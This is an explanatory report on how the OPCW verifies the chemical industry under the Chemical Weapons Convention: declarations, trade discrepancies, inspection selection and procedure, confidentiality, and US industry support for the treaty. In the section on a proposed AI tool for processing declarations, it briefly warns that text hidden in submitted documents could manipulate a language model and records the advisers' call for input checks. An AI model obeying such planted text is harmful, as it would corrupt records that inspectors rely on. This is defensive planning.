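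The Secretariat then looks for errors and gaps and asks the government to explain them. In a 2004 decision, the Executive Council urged states to send at least an initial response within 90 days. If the problem prevents the Secretariat from determining whether it may inspect a site, it sends a reminder after 60 days and reports the unanswered request to the Council after 90. This check may catch a typing error, but it will not catch a deliberate lie that is consistent from form to form.

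### What Britain collects

The UK National Authority contacts about 350 organisations each year, most of which are never named to the OPCW in The Hague. The table shows how many organisations filed on the previous year's activity, using figures from the annual report of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. An organisation may count under more than one heading.

| Year of filing | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Unscheduled organic chemicals | National totals only |
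|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 132 | – |
| 2004 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 142 | 281 |
| 2013 | 1 | 19 | 5 | 93 | 291 |
| 2025 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 66 | 253 |

The last column covers firms that handle Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals in amounts too small for a site declaration, and traders that import or export them. Britain sets no minimum quantity for this reporting, so it can add up the small users' amounts and see whether the country as a whole has passed a threshold. The drawback is that 253 organisations fill in forms so that the government can send the OPCW a short list of totals. British officials also learn from the forms who holds the smaller amounts, which the OPCW does not know.

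The number of organisations declaring unscheduled organic chemicals peaked at 153 in 1998 and has since fallen by more than half. The department does not explain the decline. Plants may have closed, companies may have merged, or output may have dropped below the 200-tonne threshold. Only a closure would remove the equipment and staff that made the site worth declaring. By 2025, no British organisation was declaring a plant for Schedule 3 production.

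India's declared OCPFs, by contrast, rose from 360 in 2007 to 602 in 2023, according to NACWC's *Declarations*. India counts facilities and Britain counts organisations, so the totals are not directly comparable, but the reporting work has grown for India's National Authority while it has shrunk for Britain's. India also requires declarations from Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 facilities below the site thresholds, and from companies that trade in these chemicals without making them.

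### How many governments file on time

According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), which also dates each filing, 90 States Parties declared activities for 2024, 69 of them by the deadline of 31 March 2025. Another 11 filed "nil" declarations to report that they had nothing to declare, seven of them on time. Overall, about three in four of these states filed on time, almost the same rate as for 2023.

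Of the 21 states that declared activities late, ten did so in April 2025, within about a month of the deadline. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia were one day late. Indonesia did not file until August, Turkmenistan until November, and Kuwait until 30 March 2026, nearly a year after the deadline. Until then, the Secretariat had no Kuwaiti figures for 2024 to compare with those of Kuwait's trading partners.

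Sixty-six states with activities to declare for 2025 met the deadline of 31 March 2026, and six more filed nil declarations on time. Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore had warned the Secretariat that they expected difficulties, as a 2007 decision calls for. Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which had both declared on time for 2024, missed the deadline.

Governments are better at filing forecasts on time. Twenty-one of the 24 states that planned Schedule 1 production in 2026 met the deadline, as did 35 of the 37 that planned activities at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites. These states probably have larger industries and more experienced authorities than the average member. Forecasts also require less information, since they leave out OCPFs and national totals.

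All these rates make the system look somewhat better than it is, because they count only the states that eventually filed. Ninety-two States Parties submitted nothing for 2024. Most of them probably had nothing to declare, but some may have plants or trade that their governments have never recorded. A state without activities has little reason to send a nil declaration, so the OPCW cannot tell from a missing declaration alone whether a state has nothing to declare or has unrecorded activities.

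### When two states report the same trade

Almost everything in a declaration comes from one government, which got it from its own firms. Trade figures are the exception, because the exporting and importing states each report how much of a scheduled chemical passed between them. If a government hid a purchase of precursors, the seller's government might still declare the sale. Comparing the two figures is the only check in the system that can be done from documents alone and uses two independent reports.

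The check works well for Schedule 1, where the amounts are tiny and states must notify the OPCW before a transfer. States Parties declared 29 such transfers for 2023, and the sending and receiving states both reported 28 of them. Only the receiving state reported the other one.

It works badly for Schedules 2 and 3. States Parties declared 1,613 transfers of these chemicals between one another for 2023, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those 807 (70%), involving 89 States Parties. States reported moving about 9,336 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals that year.

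One cause was that governments understood "import" and "export" differently. According to the World Trade Organization, the States Parties did not agree on what the words meant until 2008, when they defined them for declarations in terms of physical movement. Without a shared definition, one authority might record a sale where the contract was signed and another where the ship unloaded. The 2008 guidelines are voluntary, and governments that use the same definition may still collect their figures differently.

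Honest reports of the same shipment can easily diverge. Suppose that in late December a firm sends 80 tonnes of a 50% solution of a Schedule 3 chemical to a buyer abroad. The exporting state correctly declares 40 tonnes. The importing state may declare 80 because it relies on a customs form that gives the weight of the whole cargo. It may count the goods when they arrive in January and include them in the following year's declaration. If it has no law requiring traders to report, it may declare nothing. Each of these would produce a discrepancy even though the chemical reached its intended destination.

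Thresholds add more confusion to the trade records. A state that exports more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in total must name every country it sold to, though it may write "<30 tonnes" for small buyers. A buyer that imported less than 30 tonnes in total does not have to declare its imports. This probably explains part of a gap in the records for 2023, in which 124 States Parties appear as traders in Schedule 3 chemicals but only 102 filed a declaration of any kind. At least 22 states therefore appear only in their partners' reports. When a partner is outside the treaty, there is no second report. Seven States Parties declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three such countries for 2023. The treaty does not allow trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members.

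The OPCW's report on 2024 records that the Secretariat followed up discrepancies with the states concerned, but gives no figure for how many the governments resolved. The 90-day target for answering questions about declarations does not apply to discrepancies, because it covers only questions that involve no other State Party. To settle a discrepancy, two National Authorities have to go back to their own firms and compare shipping records without disclosing commercial secrets. The OPCW added advice on protecting such secrets to its handbook in 2022.

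When seven in ten large transfers fail to match, a mismatch is almost no evidence that a state has diverted chemicals, and a government that was hiding imports would be hard to tell apart from others. If only one in twenty failed, each mismatch would deserve an investigation. Checking for mismatches still has some value as a deterrent, because a buyer cannot be sure that the seller's report will go unnoticed. But the check would need far more accurate data to flag diversion reliably, and it could never detect chemicals that a country makes and misuses at home.

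### A proposal to process declarations with AI

Nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that file declarations use non-standard formats, including print, handwriting and various electronic files, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers. Declarations may be in any of six languages and run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. OPCW staff have to type the non-standard ones into the database by hand, which is slow and introduces new errors. Old declarations on paper or in poor scans are especially hard to search.

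The advisers recommend an AI system that would convert each declaration, old or new, into machine-readable text, translate it into English where necessary, and extract the chemicals, quantities and sites into a common structure. A human expert would check and correct each record before approving it for a secure database. Staff could search the database by meaning as well as by exact words, so they could connect records that use different names for the same kind of chemical.

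The proposal follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safeguards department has begun to develop AI tools for the reports it receives from governments. The advisers borrow its rule that software must preserve a declaration exactly as the state made it, mistakes included. This matters because a declaration is a legal statement by a government. If software changed 300 tonnes to 30 because the larger number looked wrong, it would erase an inconsistency that an analyst should see. The system would also log who checked and approved each record, so the OPCW could trace an error to the software or to a person.

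Declarations contain trade secrets, and the OPCW keeps them on computers with no connection to outside networks. The advisers want any AI model to run inside that closed system, which rules out sending declarations to a commercial chatbot over the internet. They also warn that text hidden in a submitted document could manipulate a language model, and they call for checks on the model's inputs. They propose starting with a small batch of declarations under close supervision and expanding only as the results justify it. They would also set an error rate that triggers a review.

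The case for the system is strongest where the work is tedious and a person can easily check the result against the original page. It would spare staff much of the typing and make almost three decades of records available for comparison. For new declarations, a cheaper remedy would be for all governments to file in the standard electronic format, but the OPCW has had limited success in getting them to do so. It released no new version of its declaration software in 2024, partly because states showed too little demand for new features. Its separate project to modernise the database for industry declarations was about 40% complete at the end of that year and due for delivery at the end of 2026, so any AI tool would have to work with a database that is still changing.

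The advisers also expect AI to help staff identify transfer discrepancies more easily. It could remove those caused by typing errors in The Hague, and it might sort the rest by likely cause, for example by flagging pairs of figures where one is exactly double the other. But the Secretariat already knows of hundreds of discrepancies a year. The shipping papers that would explain them stay with the exporter and the importer until their National Authorities ask for them, so software in The Hague cannot check them.

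## How plants are chosen and inspected

Comparing documents can show that two governments disagree about a shipment, but the OPCW has to send inspectors to find out what a plant is making. There are far more sites than it can visit. At the end of 2024, 5,072 industrial facilities were open to routine inspection, and the OPCW carried out 200 inspections that year.

### Which sites are open to inspection

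For most classes of site, the treaty's Verification Annex sets a higher threshold for inspection than for declaration, so a declared site is not necessarily open to inspection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the text in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

Every declared Schedule 1 facility is open to inspection. A Schedule 2 site is open if one of its plants has handled more than ten times the quantity that triggers a declaration: 10 kg of BZ, 1 tonne of any other Schedule 2A chemical, or 10 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical. The same years count as for a declaration. A Schedule 3 site is open if it makes more than 200 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in a year, counting only chemicals that each exceed the 30-tonne declaration threshold. An OCPF site is open if it makes more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in total, or if one of its plants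 makes more than 200 tonnes of a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

The gap between the two thresholds is a weakness, because a plant that makes 45 tonnes of insecticide a year, like the one in the earlier example, could probably make a dangerous amount of nerve agent.

The table uses figures from the OPCW's report on 2024. The average wait is the number of sites open to inspection divided by the number of inspections that year.

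| Class | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average wait | Inspector days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years | 8 |

Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 facilities make up 5% of those open to inspection but took 44% of the days inspectors spent on industry. This fits the schedules' ranking of chemicals by danger. It is less obvious why a Schedule 3 site should wait slightly longer for an inspection than an OCPF, which makes no scheduled chemicals. One possible reason is that many OCPFs have equipment that can switch between products, which is more useful to a secret weapons programme than a large plant built to make a single chemical.

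### How the OPCW chooses among them

The OPCW selects Schedule 2 sites for inspection mainly by risk. Under Part VII of the Annex (also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), a newly declared site above the inspection threshold receives an initial inspection within a year. Inspectors use this visit to assess the site's risk. They consider the toxicity of its chemicals and end products, how much of each scheduled chemical and its ingredients it stores, how much the plant can produce, and how easily someone could convert the site to make toxic chemicals or fill containers with them. The Technical Secretariat takes these judgements into account when it decides how often and how closely to inspect the site afterwards. It must also keep the exact timing of inspections unpredictable.

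Schedule 1 facilities have no fixed inspection interval either, and the OPCW sets the frequency according to each facility's characteristics. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the UK National Authority's guide for firms, reports that in Britain's experience inspectors return to a Schedule 1 site every two to three years and to a Schedule 2 site every three to four.

The Secretariat selects Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs for inspection by a weighted random draw on a computer, so some sites are more likely to be chosen than others. One weight spreads inspections fairly across the world, and another reflects what the Secretariat knows about the site and its activities. For OCPFs, the Annex adds a third weight, proposals from States Parties, but left them to agree later on how such proposals would work. Unlike a choice by officials, a random draw prevents companies from working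 out when they will be inspected and makes it hard for governments to claim that someone singled out their industry.

The Secretariat also adjusts the draw for mixed sites, which fall into more than one class. If inspectors have already visited a mixed site under the rules for one class, the draw counts it as previously inspected under the others too. This lowers its chance of selection and reduces repeat visits to large chemical works. In all classes except Schedule 1, no site may receive more than two routine inspections a year under the rules for one class.

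### The yearly cap on each country

The treaty also limits how many Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a country can receive each year. Part IX of the Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, repeats the limit in Part VIII word for word. The combined number may not exceed three plus 5% of the sites that the country has declared in the two classes, or 20, whichever is lower. If *n* is the number of declared sites, the cap is:

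min(20, 3 + 0.05*n*)

For a country with 66 such sites, the formula gives 3 + 3.3 = 6.3, or six inspections. For a country with 1,000, it gives 3 + 50 = 53, so the limit of 20 applies instead. The formula reaches 20 at 340 sites. Above that number, the cap stays the same, so each plant a country adds reduces the average chance of a visit. The United States includes the limit of 20 in its own regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Facility agreements*, 2024).

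The cap limits inspections much more tightly in countries with large industries. Inspectors could visit up to 9% of the first country's sites in a year, but only 2% of the second's. At that rate, the average site in the second country would wait at least 50 years for an inspection. Worldwide, about 3% of the sites open to inspection in these two classes were inspected in 2024. At that average, the second country would have around 30 inspections a year, so the cap removes about a third of the inspections it would otherwise receive.

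In the first country, the same average would produce only two inspections a year, so the cap would rarely matter. But Britain seems to have reached its cap in 2024. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that 69 British organisations declared unscheduled organic chemicals that year and one declared a Schedule 3 chemical. If each had one site, Britain's cap was six. Britain received six OCPF inspections in 2024 and three in 2025.

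The negotiators presumably wanted to reassure the countries with the largest industries that inspectors would not visit constantly. Most of the world's chemical plants are of no interest to a weapons inspector, so a low rate of visits may be acceptable. But the cap makes inspection least likely in countries with thousands of declared commercial plants, so a government that wanted to hide illegal production in such a plant would have the best chance there.

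### From 241 inspections a year to 200

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections in every year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, when the COVID-19 pandemic made travel difficult, and then rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. The pandemic can explain the fall, but probably not why the number stopped rising at 200. In its account of the 2024 inspections, the OPCW attributes that figure to the programme and budget, which the Conference adopts, but does not explain why the Conference had not returned to 241. Inspectors completed every planned visit, so the lower number was a choice by the member governments.

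To stretch its travel budget, the Secretariat sends one team to more than one site on the same trip. It arranged 54 of these sequential missions in 2024, up from 48 the year before. The team stayed in one country on 42 of them and crossed a border on 12. These trips save on flights but do not shorten the work at each site.

The lost inspections matter most for OCPFs. If the OPCW restored all 41 and used them on OCPFs, the average wait would fall from 32 years to 25. At the 2024 rate, an average OCPF has a 3% chance of a visit in any year and, if the draws are independent, about a 27% chance over ten years. A company that plans to stay in business for decades should therefore expect an inspection, but someone who needs a plant for only a few months to make an illegal batch is much less likely to get a routine visit.

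### Notice and time limits

The National Authority gets between one and five days' notice of an inspection. The table is based on the British guide and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections* (2021).

| Class | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Records that inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team enters the country (72 hours for an initial inspection) | No general limit; the site's own agreement may set one | Past three years and the current year |
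| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours | Past three years and the current year |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | Past year and the current year |
| OCPF | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | Past year and the current year |

The inspectors and the government can agree to extend any of these time limits. After the inspection, the team has up to 24 more hours at the site to write its report. A challenge inspection has a shorter notice period of 12 hours.

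Notice is a compromise. Without it, the site might not have the right staff or records ready, and the inspectors would waste part of their time. But notice also helps a company with something to hide. In five days it could move a stock of chemicals, though it would find it much harder to replace a reactor or rewrite a year of production logs, invoices and delivery notes so that they still agreed. In 2024 the States Parties discussed lengthening the notice, which would make both planning and concealment easier.

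### From the telephone call to the plant gate

If the OPCW notifies the UK National Authority at 9 a.m. on a Wednesday that it will inspect a British OCPF, the inspectors are not allowed to arrive at the site before 9 a.m. the following Monday. The National Authority telephones the company's contact as soon as it hears, then confirms in writing who is coming, what they will look at and what the site has to provide. If the company asks, officials can visit beforehand to explain the procedure and the company's legal duties.

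According to Part II of the Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the Secretariat sends every State Party the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of its inspectors before any inspection, and each state must reply within 30 days whether it accepts them. The Mexican chemist Ruiz Loyola, in *The OPCW and the industry*, adds that a state cannot object to an inspector once it has received notice of the inspection. Without that rule, a government could delay a visit by rejecting the team at the last moment. Inspectors also have privileges and immunities like those of diplomats, which cover their equipment and any samples they take.

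On Sunday evening the team, normally two to four inspectors, lands at one of Britain's six designated airports. An escort from the National Authority meets them, usually two officials from the department and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. The team leader hands over a mandate signed by the Director-General, which names the site and sets out the aims of the inspection. The escorts check the inspectors' United Nations passports and compare their equipment, which arrives in sealed bags, with an OPCW-approved list. They must get the team to the plant within 12 hours of its arrival.

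The escorts stay with the inspectors until they leave Britain. They must see that the inspectors get everything they are entitled to, because the United Kingdom is the party whose compliance is being checked. They also protect the company's secrets, limit the disruption to its work and make sure that the inspectors keep within their mandate. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) likewise leads and escorts inspections at the facilities it regulates. The escort probably reassures a plant manager facing foreign inspectors for the first time, but it also means that inspectors never work at a site without officials of the government they are checking.

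### Inside the plant

Monday begins with a briefing by the company, which may last up to three hours but usually takes about one. The briefing is important because the inspectors arrive knowing very little. An OCPF declaration does not describe the manufacturing processes, so they may only now learn what the plant does. The company explains the site's history, layout and products, the basis for its declaration, any concerns about secrecy, and any scheduled chemicals it keeps for other reasons. The team then locks its equipment and papers in a room that it seals whenever it goes out.

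After an optional tour, the inspectors propose a plan for the visit and discuss it with the escort and the company. They walk through the plants that make the declared chemicals, and typically also ask to see control rooms, pilot plants, laboratories, warehouses, workshops and waste treatment. They may want to enter closed plants too. They talk to the people who run each area and may watch staff take a stock count, but they do not operate the site's equipment.

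Some of the questions have little to do with the chemical that prompted the inspection. The British guide tells firms to expect questions about air filters, vapour detectors, high-security fencing and the number of reactors made of glass-lined steel or other corrosion-resistant materials. Inspectors also ask which medicines the first-aid room holds and where the nearest hospital is. The guide doesn't say why, but a plausible reason is that work with nerve agents or their precursors needs unusual precautions. If a plant makes an ordinary solvent but has air filtration and antidotes for something far more toxic, its operators would need to explain why.

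The treaty directs inspectors at an OCPF to the declared plants. If they want to see another part of the site to clear up an ambiguity, they and the government must agree on the extent of their access. The same rule applies to Schedule 3 sites. At a Schedule 2 site, the government has a stronger duty to give them access to other parts of the site, under the terms of a prior agreement for the site or, if there is none, under the rules that allow a site to protect confidential information.

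### Checking the records

When they have seen the plant, the inspectors sit down with the documents behind the declaration. For scheduled chemicals they draw up a mass balance, which compares everything that came into the site or was made there with everything that left, was used up or remains. Suppose that a Schedule 2 site began the year with 4 tonnes of thiodiglycol and bought another 30. It turned 27 tonnes into an additive for plastics and sent 1 tonne away as waste. It should then have 6 tonnes in stock:

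4 + 30 − 27 − 1 = 6

If the tank holds 6 tonnes, the figures balance. If it holds 4, the inspectors will ask about the missing 2 tonnes. The chemical may have leaked, somebody may have mislaid an invoice for a sale, or somebody may have diverted the chemical.

The method is good at finding carelessness and clumsy theft, but it is weaker against a company that falsifies its records consistently, because the company supplies the figures. Inspectors can make such fraud harder by comparing records that different people made for different purposes, such as production logs, sales invoices, delivery notes and stock counts, since the company would have to change all of them to match.

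Inspectors have a simpler task at an OCPF, because they only have to confirm which range the site's total production falls in and a few facts about its plants. They do not trace individual chemicals to customers. India's CWC National Authority likewise tells firms that the material balance covers only the products within the scope of the inspection.

The treaty also gives inspectors less access to records at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, where they may see them only if they and the government agree that it would help. At a Schedule 2 site, the government must provide access to records as appropriate. British law largely makes up for this difference by placing duties on firms. Under the Chemical Weapons Act, a firm commits an offence if it fails to keep adequate records or refuses inspectors sufficient access.

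### Samples

Inspectors can also have samples analysed to check whether a site has scheduled chemicals that it did not declare. This is the only part of a routine inspection that doesn't depend on what the company says or writes down. Site employees take the samples while the inspectors and the escort watch, after everyone has agreed on the place and time.

The team brings its own instruments and needs a laboratory of about 20 square metres at or near the site, with power, water and preferably a fume cupboard. Two extra inspectors usually join the team to do the analysis. If on-site analysis is impossible, the samples can go to another laboratory nearby. In Britain, they can also go to an OPCW-designated laboratory as a last resort. For Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the treaty allows analysis at a designated laboratory elsewhere only to settle an ambiguity, and only if the government agrees.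 American law puts further limits on samples.

The Annex provides that inspectors "shall" carry out sampling and analysis at Schedule 2 sites and "may" do so at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. In practice they rarely do it anywhere. The OPCW took samples for analysis in 11 inspections in 2015, six in 2019, none in 2021 or 2022, and six in 2024. At least one of the six in 2024 was at a British OCPF, so at most five of that year's 42 Schedule 2 inspections included sampling. Sampling takes equipment, people and time, and most inspections raise no doubt that a sample would settle. But doing it so rarely removes much of its deterrent value, since a company making something it should not could reasonably bet that nobody would test for it.

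A positive result is not conclusive by itself. The report form requires inspectors to list any false positives and explain how they ruled them out. A trace of a scheduled chemical may also have an innocent source, such as an impurity in a raw material. The company can explain it before the team leaves.

### What the inspectors report

On Tuesday, when the 24 hours allowed for an OCPF are up, the team starts writing its preliminary findings. It shows a draft to the escorts and the company, who can correct mistakes and point out sensitive business information. The team leader and a government representative sign the final version. By signing, the government only acknowledges the findings, and it can attach comments. Before the inspectors leave, the escorts check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are not taking any documents without the company's consent.

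The team leader then discusses the findings with supervisors in The Hague and may revise the report. The National Authority usually receives the final version within two weeks and can comment on it. The report and comments go to the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection, who closes the case with a letter if no issues remain.

The OPCW sorts problems into three grades. The mildest is a recommendation to provide further information, which covers errors such as an outdated company name, a wrong address or a production figure in the wrong range. The site normally corrects these in its next declaration.

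The second is an "issue requiring further attention", which applies when the declaration omitted a plant or a scheduled chemical, or gave seriously inaccurate quantities. The government must then act, for example by correcting and resubmitting the declaration. These cases mostly occur at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites.

The most serious grade is an "uncertainty". Inspectors record one if missing records prevent them from completing a mass balance, or if they did not see enough of the site to confirm that it has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Although an uncertainty is not a finding that anyone made a weapon, every other State Party may take it as a sign that the inspected country is breaking the treaty, so governments have a strong reason to prevent one. The inspectors may give their opinion on the grade before they leave, but the formal decision comes later in The Hague.

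These rules limit what an inspection report can establish. The inspectors can confirm that the declared figures match the records, and report that they found no sign of Schedule 1 chemicals in the places they saw. They cannot certify that the country has no chemical weapons, because they have looked at only one site over a limited period. They also cannot rule that a state has violated the treaty, because the Executive Council and the Conference decide that.

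### How firms protect their secrets

A chemical company may worry more about its competitors than about the OPCW. Inspectors come from many countries, have technical training and may later work for someone else. A process temperature or a customer list could be worth more to a rival than anything in the declaration. The treaty therefore limits what inspectors see at the site and what happens to the information afterwards.

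One limit on inspections is the facility agreement, a contract between the government and the OPCW that sets out how inspections of a particular site will proceed. Schedule 1 facilities and Schedule 2 sites generally have one, and the government can ask for one at other sites. For a Schedule 2 site, the parties are supposed to conclude the agreement within 90 days of the initial inspection, unless they agree that they don't need one. The American model, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, covers the frequency and intensity of inspections, the maximum size of the team and the language used for communication. An agreement lets a company settle awkward questions before inspectors arrive. If it conflicts with the treaty, the treaty prevails.

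At the site, the company can use managed access. It may put away unrelated papers, log off computers, cover unrelated equipment or displays, and limit the number of inspectors who enter a sensitive area. It can also offer random selective access. For example, if a warehouse has forty rooms and the company does not want outsiders in all of them, the inspectors choose a few at random. Because the company could not know which rooms they would pick, a clean result is some evidence that the other rooms are clean too. The same technique works for filing cabinets, with the company blacking out unrelated secrets in the papers that the inspectors select.

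A company that uses managed access must still show that it is complying. If it covers a reactor with a sheet, it has to satisfy the inspectors in some other way that the reactor has nothing to do with the treaty. The UK National Authority advises firms to use these measures sparingly, because a site that routinely covers things up will attract suspicion and more questions.

Once the information leaves the plant, the treaty's Confidentiality Annex applies. The Annex has the same legal force as the treaty's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* repeats Article VIII's rule that the organisation may ask only for what it needs. The same principle limits chemical analysis. Inspectors test for undeclared scheduled chemicals and do not need to learn the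 recipe of a commercial product.

The Annex also requires a system for classifying information, and the OPCW (1997) set one out in the confidentiality policy it issued within weeks of the treaty's entry into force. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) explains that the classification level depends on how much damage disclosure could do, including to a company, and how much of an advantage it could give someone else. A formula that is useless to a weapons maker can therefore still deserve a high classification. Within the OPCW, only staff who need commercially sensitive information for their work may see it. The company has a say in how the OPCW classifies the inspection report, and the British guide suggests giving the report the same level as the declaration.

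The remedies for a leak are weaker. OPCW staff sign individual secrecy agreements, and the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the Director-General to investigate promptly if there is sufficient indication that someone has broken the rules. A commission exists to settle disputes over confidentiality, and the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW drew up its rules before the treaty took effect. But the treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a firm that lost a trade secret could not simply claim compensation from it. National law gives some protection against domestic leaks. In Britain, unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act is a crime, with a few defined exceptions.

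There is no well-documented public case of a company losing a trade secret through a routine OPCW inspection. That is encouraging after thousands of visits, but it does not prove that no such loss has occurred. A firm might never discover how a rival learned its process, or might prefer to keep the loss private.

### What routine inspections find

The 200 inspections in 2024 produced no uncertainties. More than half (108) ended with a recommendation to provide further information in declarations, and 11 ended with an issue requiring further attention, which meant that something needed prompt action.

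The high rate of small corrections shows how inaccurate declarations become when nobody checks them. Errors such as a wrong address or an outdated company name are not alarming, since they don't indicate weapons activity. Most OCPFs go decades without a visit, so many of their declarations probably contain similar mistakes today.

The 11 more serious cases are harder to interpret. They include plants that carried on declarable activities without declaring them, scheduled chemicals missing from the forms, and large errors in quantities. The OPCW's figures do not break the cases down by type or name the sites, which protects the companies but leaves outsiders unable to tell a clerical error from a suspicious omission. None of the 11 became an uncertainty, which suggests that the inspectors got the access and records they needed.

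In another three cases, inspectors arrived at an OCPF and found that it was not subject to inspection, because of errors in the declaration. A company might have reported a blend of purchased chemicals as its own production, or put its output in too high a range. Three out of 137 is about 2%. If the same rate held for all 4,441 OCPFs on the list, around 100 would not belong there, though the sample is so small that this is only a very rough estimate. Each such mistake uses up one of the OPCW's few inspections. A site that wrongly fails to declare is a bigger problem, because the computer can select only from the sites that governments have reported.

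## Why American industry backed the treaty and how Congress wrote it into law

No inspection system for the chemical industry could work well without the United States. The country had roughly 20,000 chemical plants and about a third of the world's production capacity, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. American firms could probably have defeated the treaty in the Senate, but their main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, helped to write the inspection rules and then lobbied for ratification.

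### From fighting a ban to helping write one

The industry had opposed an earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Companies that had made poison gas during the First World War helped persuade the Senate not to ratify it. The United States ratified it only in 1975. By then, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War had convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image.

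The association, whose members owned more than 90% of American chemical capacity, began to support a global ban in 1978. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to protect. They also wanted to influence the text rather than be handed an unsatisfactory one, and they knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look bad.

The Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s made that last concern more pressing. Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale, made partly from precursors that foreign companies had sold it. In October 1987, during the war, the association's board formally committed the industry to work for the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment credits Iraq's attacks with reviving the negotiations but does not link them directly to the board's decision, so the timing only suggests a connection.

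Two years later, at a conference in Canberra, diplomats met representatives of companies with about 95% of the world's chemical capacity. The conference led to an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva, where governments were negotiating the treaty. The forum won several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be and protect trade secrets.

The industry wanted inspections to cover more plants than governments did. Drafts of the treaty focused on plants that handled listed chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors. This would have made cheating harder and spread the burden of inspection to competitors elsewhere. The American government liked the idea at first but then worried about exposing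 sensitive military sites, while some developing countries feared for their young industries. The negotiators widened the inspections, but by less than the companies had asked.

### Practice inspections at working plants

Governments tested the draft rules in more than 200 trial inspections at their own sites and at private plants. The first American trial took place in February 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia that made dimethyl methylphosphonate, a Schedule 2 chemical that has commercial uses but can also be turned into nerve agent. In the second, held in March 1990 at an Alcolac plant in Baltimore that made thiodiglycol, the team worked from an initial declaration, carried out a first inspection, prepared a facility agreement and then returned for a routine visit. In September 1990 a third team practised a challenge inspection at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana, where it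 had to negotiate what it could see.

These exercises seem to have changed minds. Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive who led the association's work on the treaty, said in 1989 that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the treaty, quoted the remark at a Senate hearing on 15 April 1997. Frederick Webber, the association's president, replied that the industry had since tested the procedures and that Carpenter was now satisfied with them.

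The trials also produced the first figures on cost. The company in the first American exercise spent about 100 working hours and $10,000 preparing for it. Industry representatives doubted that a real visit by foreign inspectors would be so cheap. The Defense Department estimated $200,000 to $500,000 for a large, complex site with secret military work. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that range might be too high, because it included one-off purchases and probably too many staff.

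The Commerce Department expected about 40 routine inspections of American commercial sites a year. At $10,000 each, these would cost the companies $400,000 a year. Even at $500,000 each, which is very unlikely, the total would be $20 million, in an industry with annual sales of more than $365 billion. These sums leave out the cost of preparing declarations, for which there was no comparable estimate.

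### How much trade was at risk

The treaty also gave companies a commercial reason to want their government to join. Three years after it took effect, members would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Members also had to obtain assurances about the end use of Schedule 3 chemicals they sold to non-members. American negotiators had insisted on penalties for countries that stayed out, but the penalties would fall on American firms if the Senate rejected the treaty. President Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned that these firms could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

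The association's estimates of the trade at risk varied. In 1996 it put the exports at risk at $600 million a year. By March 1997, according to Helms, it had cut its upper estimate of lost sales to $227 million. Webber told the committee in April that the correct figure for imports and exports together was $500 million to $600 million. Helms added that one pesticide, amiton, made up more than half of the $227 million and went mostly to countries that had not ratified. Webber could not confirm this. If Helms was right, ratification would not have saved those sales for long, because the treaty also bans members from selling amiton to non-members.

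By any of these estimates, only a small part of the business was at stake. The industry exported about $60 billion a year, so a loss of $227 million would have been about 0.4% of exports, and even $600 million would have been 1%. Webber called the estimate "the tip of the iceberg" but gave no number for the rest. The prospect of lost trade probably helped in lobbying senators whose states had chemical plants. But it does not explain why the association had supported a ban since 1978, long before the trade rules existed.

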